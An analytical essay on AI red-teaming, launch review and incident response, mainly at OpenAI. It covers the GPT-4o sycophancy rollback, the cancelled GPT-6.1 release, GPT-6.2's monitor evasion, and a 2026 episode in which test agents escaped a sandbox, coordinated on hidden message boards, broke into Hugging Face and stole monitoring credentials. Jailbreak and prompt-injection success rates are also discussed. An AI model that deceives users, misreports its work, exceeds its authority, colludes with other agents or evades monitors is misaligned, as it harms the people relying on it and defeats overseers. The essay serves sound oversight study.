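In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes takes less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that OpenAI had cut resources as well as time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also covered the story, but all three articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they count as one source. Eight people is a respectable number for an anonymous story, though none of them could be questioned in public as NASA's managers were.

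A few days can be enough to find a serious fault. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, needed six hours to find a general way past GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber requests. Rare faults take longer to find. If runs are independent and a model fails in one out of fifty, a tester needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If it fails in one out of ten thousand, the tester needs about 30,000.

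Automated tools can do much of that counting, but people still have to choose what to try and judge the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that only specialists could reliably assess answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. A short deadline therefore does the most harm where the work depends on a few experts. It also leaves less time for repairs and retests, which come last.

Outsiders' time at OpenAI varied a great deal in 2026:

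- Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at first had two days on site, and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- Under a voluntary American scheme, developers can offer the government a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* describes.
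- Transluce, a research lab that began work as an embedded evaluator in November, has six weeks. Apollo Research, another of the embedded evaluators, has four months and a team of six, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post.

The three investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details or was overconfident. As their case suggests, volume alone is a poor measure of access, because a team with too few days may overlook a finding already in its files.

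Four months is a real improvement on a few days, but when testers get access also matters. In September OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. The November agreements supplied both. METR will examine one large training run, including intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. Testers who see a fault at that stage can report it before the company has built a product on the model.

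The number of testers can also be a misleading measure of red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. These partners tried the model on real tasks, which reveals everyday failures, whereas a red team looks for failures that ordinary users rarely provoke.

### From the attack to the written report

Ren and colleagues give two examples of inertia during the attack. In the first, an interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, where defences have already been built. He was a university researcher, so his account is weaker evidence about companies than a company tester's would be. In the second, the risk expert's manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid methods already described online, since the engineers would have fixed those.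 This left nobody on the team responsible for checking whether the engineers had fixed them.

Automation could reduce this dependence on what testers happen to think of. Eleven of the red teamers in the study had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or unsuited to the work. Microsoft built its own tool and uses it heavily. Money may explain the difference, since one interviewee's red team consisted of four part-time interns, who could not build such a tool.

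The work also wears testers down. Ren and colleagues heard from testers who spend their days looking at disturbing material, and most said their companies offered no formal psychological support. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose company funds research on the problem, say testers must be able to step away when they need to.

A red teamer usually writes the report, but her standing affects how people read it. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. An intern who reports that a senior engineer's design is unsound starts at a disadvantage, whatever the evidence. In several organisations, the red teamers also proposed the repairs. That can speed up a fix, but red teamers who must propose repairs may be tempted to leave out problems they cannot solve.

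Outside testers can write what they like to the company but have difficulty telling anyone else. OpenAI's 2025 terms require them to sign non-disclosure agreements and get the company's approval before publishing. OpenAI says it uses this approval step to check confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it published also class any results from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the result.

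Apollo's November 2026 terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo still cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These limits matter because publication is the only pressure an outside tester can apply when a company ignores its report.

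### Ranking, repair and retest

Someone then has to decide how serious the finding is. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why this is harder for harmful AI output than for an ordinary software flaw, which engineers can usually reproduce and explain. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tester may not know what caused it or how often it would recur. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. A manager who wants a low severity rating can use any of these uncertainties to justify it.

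Written criteria narrow that freedom, but they also exclude some risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies. Evidence that a model is unusually good at manipulating people therefore has to go through a different process from evidence that it can help with a cyberattack.

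At Microsoft, the red team's task is only to identify risks, and the product team is responsible for fixing them. This arrangement worked for the video-processing flaw, which the product's engineers fixed by updating the faulty component and isolating it from the network. That repair was easy, but faults in a product's design are harder to fix.

Ren and colleagues found resistance here. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red-teaming that began just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a missed release date. A red teamer at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

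Another outsourced team, testing a weather-prediction system, showed that it could interfere with the sensors behind the forecasts. When the team used the system to produce false disaster reports, the leaders at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion. When they understood the implications, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The testers and the leaders both knew about the flaw, but the defenders had no means of repairing it. The leaders had the authority to order a redesign but refused to act on the finding, much as managers at Thiokol refused to act on Boisjoly's.

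After a repair, somebody should attack the system again, because the repair can introduce a new fault or block the reported example but not close variants of it. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models, repeatedly attacking and repairing them.

The last step can easily fail, as it did with GPT-5.5. AISI beat the model's safeguards within six hours and told OpenAI about the weakness, and OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, and its own staff could test the fix, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

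OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more systematic routine. OpenAI tested Astra against attacks that had worked in earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with automated attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed set of known attacks came from an attacker model that was not used in training. These prompts help reveal whether a model has learned to resist only the attacks it was trained on.

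By the time these results reach whoever decides on release, they are mostly numbers. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. An executive could reasonably read that as solved. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, somebody who made 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once:

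1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.19.

With a thousand attempts the chance would be 88%. Real attempts are not independent, and production safeguards add protection, so these figures are not forecasts. But because repeated attempts raise the chance of a failure, OpenAI also reports a stricter score on its multi-turn jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

Test results can also be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. The executives who approved the launch presumably saw the uncorrected scores.

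### Near the product or far from it

Ren and colleagues propose involving red teams from the start of development, before a company has invested so much in a design that it is unwilling to change it. They also want testers to study actual users, both vulnerable people and those who intend harm. When asked whom they were protecting, several interviewees gave only vague answers, such as teenagers or customers. The researchers suggest partly automated tools that leave testers to define harm, and they call for leaders to decide in advance how to balance safety and business aims.

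These remedies can conflict. A red team that joins early will meet less resistance, but after months with the developers it may come to share their assumptions, which could make inertia worse. To counter this, Ren and colleagues propose bringing in members of the public and using lists of known risks to look for gaps. They admit that such lists can backfire, because defenders who read them first will strengthen exactly those points.

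Independent advisers and testers know less about a product than the people who build it. The psychologists who advised the therapy company understood their questionnaires but not how generative AI worked, and users disliked receiving long clinical questionnaires from a program. An outside red team may likewise spend its first week learning what any engineer on the product could have told it.

Working for another company does not guarantee independence either. The study's clearest accounts of pressure, about the boss who wanted the blue team to win and the furious leaders of the weather project, both came from outsourced red teamers. They were outside the product team but still depended on people who wanted a good result. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, similarly objects that OpenAI can choose which of its staff the embedded evaluators speak to and in many cases approves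 the members of the evaluators' teams.

Microsoft's arrangement lies between the two. Its red team works across the company, so it can learn about products without belonging to any one product team. This seems the better default, provided the red team can take a disputed rating past the product manager to whoever decides on release. The red team benefits most from working closely with the product team when setting the scope and planning the attack, because ignorance of the product wastes time. It needs more independence when ranking findings and retesting, because the product team gains from a mild verdict. A company could therefore have product engineers help plan the attack but keep them out of the decision on whether the repair worked. No study has compared release outcomes under these arrangements, so this judgement is based on a few dozen accounts and the incentives they describe.

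### Can red-teaming become a formality?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent industry cases and the research literature, and concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They still think it useful, and propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Ren and colleagues suggest that a practice can become a formality when it is hard to tell whether it makes anything safer, because the organisation can end up measuring whether staff followed the procedure. Fear for its reputation then gives the organisation a reason to keep the results private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the practice works either.

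Bullwinkel and colleagues, who red-team AI systems at Microsoft, write that no technical work can guarantee a safe system, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks, which measure kinds of harm already defined. Their team once combined a model with ordinary speech software to see whether it could run a convincing telephone scam, a danger that existing tests were not built to measure.

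The paper is good evidence that skilled attackers find real faults. It is weaker evidence against the charge that red teaming is a formality, because it doesn't report how many findings product teams fixed, postponed or rejected. The team also describes its own work, using five cases it chose.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst ways the model could be misused. OpenAI says their advice changed the final tests. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for declining the others.

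## From research to release, and user reports back to research

When testing ends, researchers hand the model to the team that will launch it and keep it running. That team also needs the test results, a list of known faults, the limits within which customers can safely use the model, and a plan for monitoring it after release. A launch can go ahead with any of these missing, and the team may not notice until users complain.

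### What the launch team receives

| What should cross | What the launch team needs to learn | What can stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether testers examined this exact version | Changes made after the tests |
| Test results | What the tests covered and what they left out | Behaviour that nobody measured |
| Known faults | How often each one occurs and whom it could hurt | Doubts that nobody has put a number on |
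| Limits of use | Who should have the model, and for what | Researchers' assumptions about users |
| Monitoring plan | Which signs should lead to withdrawal, and who decides | A route back to the people who trained the model |

OpenAI made some of this public when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, those tasks came from inside OpenAI, and customers may ask for different things. The company also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools for a customer, and at first allowed only a group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

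Much of the research on this handover predates ChatGPT. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. In 18 of the organisations, the team that built the model also ran it and let the product team connect to it. In four, the model team handed over its code or files and left the rest to the product team.

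Under both arrangements, the model team and the product team could leave the finished product untested. Five interviewees said that model teams took no responsibility for product quality and that their job ended once they had delivered a model checked for accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had no plan to test the whole system either. Some companies passed the testing to a quality department that had never tested a machine-learning product.

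Model teams also tended to test only what somebody had asked for, which was usually accuracy and data security. Only two interviewees from model teams had ever received a requirement about fairness. A launch team could therefore read a favourable report without realising that nobody had tested for the problems its users would meet. Teams could also misunderstand each other because data scientists often use "performance" to mean accuracy, while engineers use it to mean speed.

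Information travelled back from users even less reliably. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (automatic records of how a product behaves in use). These records belonged to the product or operations team, and the model team could not always see them. Four interviewees relied on the product team to tell them about problems, while others said product staff didn't know enough about machine learning to give useful feedback. One team building health software for a government client heard from the client only when something went wrong.

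The sample limits what the study can show about today's AI companies. Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited most interviewees from outside the largest technology firms, where telemetry was most common. They interviewed only five managers and no clients, and spoke to only one person in several organisations. Ten interviewees did read a draft, though, and broadly agreed with it. The lack of telemetry probably doesn't apply to OpenAI, which collects ratings from very many users, but the confusion over who tests the whole product could occur in a company of any size.

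*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) found similar difficulties. One team it describes had one software engineer for every four machine-learning scientists, so the engineers had little time to help. It recommends documenting the whole system and each part in words that every role understands, and having each part's owner approve the document and track changes. This would help teams share known facts about a model, but it would help less with unease that nobody has yet explained.

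### The Bing trial in India

A launch can also go ahead before the handover is complete. In 2022 Microsoft was preparing to use OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 in its search engine Bing. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tried the model on users in India without the board's approval.

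Kokotajlo heard about the tests in India from others. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that they had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of it, which the safety board had not reviewed. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

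OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by accident. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not brought it up in the meeting.

Microsoft's product staff knew about the trial and the safety board had the job of reviewing it, but the board depended on the product staff to submit the model. A company can remove this dependence by setting up its systems so that they cannot serve an unapproved model to the public. This is harder when two companies are involved, because the one that supplies the model may not control the other's servers.

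### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a frank account of how the update passed review.

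OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. For each one, researchers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The sycophantic update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some answers more likely and others less likely. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing the changes one at a time did not reveal the problem because each looked beneficial by itself.

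The combined model then went through several checks:

- Offline tests, which use stored questions and no live users, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they concentrated on malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide. No launch test tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
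- Expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, didn't name sycophancy as a problem. Some worried about the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet become part of launch review. The people who decided on the launch therefore had a vague warning from the testers and no measurement that could have explained it.

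OpenAI launched because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The choice was easier to defend at the time than it now looks. Expert testers probably often find a new model slightly odd, and a company that halted a launch for every such remark would release very little.

But OpenAI trusted the ratings too much. It had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, then judged the trial partly by counting thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well on both. The trial also measured which answers users preferred and how much they used the product, and flattery could raise those figures too. This was a common-cause failure, because users' liking for agreeable answers distorted both the training and the trial meant to check it. The testers' unease was valuable because it did not depend on what users liked.

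OpenAI gave the dates on which it acted, but did not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether the decision-makers spoke to those testers.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Good scores, a popular trial and some uneasy testers | Released the update |
| 27 April, a Sunday | User feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong | Changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
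| 28 April | The new instructions had reduced much of the harm | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Training had relied too heavily on short-term feedback | Published a first explanation |
| 2 May | The review had discounted its testers | Published a longer explanation |

Over a weekend, users reported the fault that the review had missed. Outside the trial, they could describe what had happened to them and share whole conversations, which explain far more than a count of ratings. OpenAI had trained directly on ratings, which didn't explain why a user liked an answer, and this had helped cause the fault. Complaints also went back to OpenAI, and although someone had to read them, they showed what was wrong.

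*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations, described a mistake in training and did not mention the testers. Someone who read only that post would not have learned that OpenAI had received a warning and launched anyway.

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle.

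These are sensible repairs. The promise to act on qualitative evidence matters most, because sycophancy tests will catch sycophancy, but the only sign of the next unfamiliar fault may again be a tester's sense that something is off. Outsiders can't easily check whether the promise is kept, because the public rarely hears when a company delays a launch.

### Small changes after a launch

OpenAI could act quickly on the Sunday night because it only had to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. Staff can rewrite these in minutes without retraining the model, but a bad edit can reach the public just as fast. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained three such episodes in 2025 involving its chatbot, Grok.

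In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. The company removed it.

On 14 May, somebody changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and it began inserting a racially charged claim about South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its process for reviewing prompts. It did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

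On the night of 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to the X version of Grok. According to the company, the update reactivated outdated instructions for about 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Grok published antisemitic messages during that time. xAI removed the old code, apologised, and said that the language model itself had not caused the problem.

The May remedies protected the prompt, so they could not have prevented the July fault, which came from the surrounding code. A company that reviews only new models and official prompts will miss other changes that affect what users see, as will anyone who retests only the language model. All three explanations come from xAI and its staff, so they are weak evidence of how many people knew about each change beforehand.

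OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy case that there was no such thing as a small launch. Taken literally, that would make urgent repairs very slow. A better rule would allow one person on duty to restore an earlier version that people have already used safely, but require a second person to approve anything new. Before approval, an automatic test could compare the old and new systems' answers to the same few hundred questions. A reviewer could then see that a supposedly minor edit had changed many answers, even if the test wasn't designed to find that exact fault.

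### The release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, explains that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It had become worse in two other areas:

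- It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.
- It was more likely to exceed its authority by continuing a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, describing a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to overcome obstacles. GPT-6.1 was less "lazy", in the company's terms, but fell slightly short of OpenAI's standard for safety and alignment. According to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*, she told reporters that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

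Much about the decision remains private. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not name the two tests on which the model did worse. The published interview gives no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 failed narrowly or badly. In her published remarks, Jain did not say who made the decision, when the researchers first reported the problem, whether anyone on the product side argued for release, or whether OpenAI's own staff continued to use the model.

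OpenAI gave something up by stopping the launch. It announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products. It also disclosed a fault in the model that few people outside the company would have known about. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate why the model had become worse and to keep refining it. The test results went back to research before any customer had used the model.

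In September 2026, OpenAI blocked a launch partly over deception, 17 months after promising to let deception block one. This may show that the company had learned from the sycophancy case, but it was also under far more pressure by then and might have held back the model under its old rules too. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower development.

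The evidence against GPT-6.1 was also easier to act on, because researchers had test results showing a decline from the previous model. GPT-4o's scores looked good, and only people's impressions of it were bad. OpenAI's 2025 promise was about cases like GPT-4o's, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 does not show how the company would handle such a case today.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. On most alignment tests GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its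 step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to misuse, and then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, which also gave users an unreliable account of its work. The later fault may well be milder, since omitting an obstacle can be less serious than misreporting the work done. Without comparable scores for both models, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted a smaller version of it.

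### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI defends its approach to launches as iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, observes how people use it, and improves its safeguards before releasing the next one. OpenAI set out this approach in a March 2025 post, which presented the path to highly capable AI as a series of steps rather than a sudden leap (Fortune, 2025).

A company can learn things from real use that it cannot learn from its own tests. Testers who ask a model for marriage advice don't return every night for three months with the same worry. In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also learned how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said this had been much less common a year earlier, so an older study of users would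 have understated it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's March 2025 post but objected that OpenAI was rewriting the history of GPT-2, a language model it had announced in 2019. OpenAI had at first withheld the full version over fears of misuse, and in the post it attributed that caution to an older way of thinking. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that it had already been iterative, because OpenAI had published GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one.

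Brundage's criticism became sharper in 2026, after David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest. In a discussion that thezvi reproduces, Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment", which he said had given companies a licence to be sloppy. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about when this speeds up the release without helping anyone learn sooner.

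An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed and called iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the world knows this because companies released their models step by step. His argument has some merit, because millions of people have seen for themselves what current systems can do, and a laboratory's private warning would have persuaded fewer of them.

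However, OpenAI learned some of the most alarming lessons of 2026 from failures in its own training and testing, and did not need to launch more products to discover them. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's cybersecurity tests, and Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents with agents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

Brundage acknowledged that the two men also mean different things by the term. If it only means that companies should not keep a model in the laboratory forever, he has no regrets about it. They disagree about which faults justify a delay. A useful test is to ask what the company would learn from a full release that it couldn't learn from a smaller one.

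A rough calculation shows why the size of a release matters. In April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each week, a full release would harm 50,000 people in the first week. A release to 1% of users would reach five million people and harm 500, which is more than enough cases for researchers to study. Harming the other 49,500 people would add very little to what the company knows.

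A small release helps only if someone can recognise the harm. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was small, but it relied on aggregate ratings, and people who enjoy flattery may never report a problem. The opt-in trials OpenAI later planned could do better, because volunteers can explain what bothers them. But these trials might still miss people in distress, who are less likely to volunteer and may be the most vulnerable to a sycophantic model.

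Brundage's objection applies only partly to the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI knew that testers were uneasy but had not identified the fault, and it learned something from public use. The objection fits GPT-6.2 better, because OpenAI disclosed at release that the model tended to omit obstacles. Disclosure helps customers who read the system card and check the model's work. Wider use could still show how often the omissions cause trouble in real jobs, but OpenAI could probably have learned that from a few hundred businesses before releasing the model to everyone else.

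## Unreleased models at work inside the company

When customers use an OpenAI model, the company can add filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within the task, and a second model that checks risky actions. Researchers often run models without these protections before any launch review, so even a strict review cannot prevent harm that a model does during this earlier use.

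The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from such research, and most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. (An agent is a model that works through tools, such as a browser or a command line.)

### Why the danger can come before release

OpenAI had a sensible reason for lowering its safeguards for ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. If a model refused to try, the test would show little about what it could do for a criminal who had overcome its refusals. OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it switched off its usual filters and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents.

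OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that adding the missing protections, ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around a test. OpenAI presents this as reassurance about its products, but the result also shows how much more dangerous the same model can be in research without those protections.

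OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. No team could have read all that work as it happened, which made supervision even harder.

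Only a few OpenAI staff used the main model, and nobody planned to launch it, so no launch review was due. A narrow rule on internal deployment might not have covered it either, because a model under test isn't yet doing work for the company.

But the model's unreleased status explains only part of the hazard. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off. The company had already approved that model and made it available to customers.

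Research has some safety advantages. Few people use an unfinished model, and a company can stop an experiment without cutting off customers. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. However, a company will only stop an experiment if somebody realises that it needs to stop.

### Four teams with a duty to watch

At least four units share that duty. The last column of the table is an inference from each unit's job.

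| Unit | What it can observe | What it might take the trouble for |
|---|---|---|
| Team running the test | Tasks, scores and agents' transcripts | Cheating on a test |
| Infrastructure | Load on shared services | An outage |
| Security | Network traffic, accounts and permissions | A software flaw to patch |
| Safety | Signs of deception or unauthorised cooperation, if it monitors the test | A fault in the model |

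All four descriptions would have been accurate in July, but a team that saw only an outage or a software flaw could repair it and restart the test. OpenAI similarly writes in the technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It promises to specify which teams must join the response and who may pause work, tell outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI still had to settle these points in August, which suggests that they had been unclear in July.

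Monitoring had the same gap. Nobody was monitoring the model itself, but security tools monitored the network and raised alerts. The systems that read a model's step-by-step reasoning mainly covered coding agents used by staff, and covered research less. Security staff could therefore see suspicious traffic but not the reasoning that would have explained it.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when

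OpenAI's researchers ran the tests. The technical report does not name the people who received the warnings or approved the restart, so the timeline can only show which teams were involved.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say whom the team told |
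| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to the test and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software service | Took the service offline and began rebuilding it |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw | Approved a restart of the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | Shut it out by 13 July |
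| 16 July | The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Hugging Face had already told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the attack | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A second security alert led OpenAI's staff to the test | Began to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
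| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI published a statement |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it did not know which model was responsible. Five days passed between the two companies' public statements, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know that it was the source of the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to check whether OpenAI was itself a victim.

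The first break-in came about 46 days after the May sighting, 14 days after the June alert and six days after the July security incident began. OpenAI took another nine days to connect the attack to its own agents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow by its later standards. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

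If staff had met OpenAI's later targets of 30 minutes to assess an alert and 35 seconds to cut off the model, the agents would have stopped at about 12:34, roughly two hours before they read the secrets. This assumes the system would have treated the alert as one of the most serious.

The stolen monitoring credentials also point to a common-cause failure. An intruder who can reach both the machines under test and the monitoring credentials may be able to defeat the sandbox and the monitoring together. OpenAI now says its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

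### Did OpenAI ignore the warnings?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The company's own account supports much of this, but the people involved made different mistakes at different times.

The May warning did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access. About 40 days later, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know the board existed. The team may have told someone without the authority to act, or may have told no one.

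In June, staff investigated the warning, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not explain why. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack can look like the test working as planned. Staff who often see alarming traffic from harmless tests may also come to regard it as normal, much as NASA did with foam strikes on the shuttle.

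What those staff learned doesn't seem to have reached their superiors either. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident didn't know about a message board that on-call responders had already identified, so information can evidently be lost within one function as well as between two.

OpenAI did act in early July. It took the damaged service offline the day it found the intrusion, withdrew the agents' credentials and told JFrog the next day. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI's mistake was to approve a restart after fixing the software, without knowing why agents had attacked the service or that they had been cooperating. Agents had set up another board by 8 July.

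Wijk and colleagues cannot settle whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner. OpenAI limited their investigation to 26 June through 13 July, almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, and the company's response was outside their scope. The evidence about the earlier warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI. These admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but OpenAI may have left out other failures.

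OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the test in June might have exposed the message board before the break-in. Acting in May could have done more, because the main model was still in training and had not fully learned the habits it later used.

### A paused model and the Medicare delay

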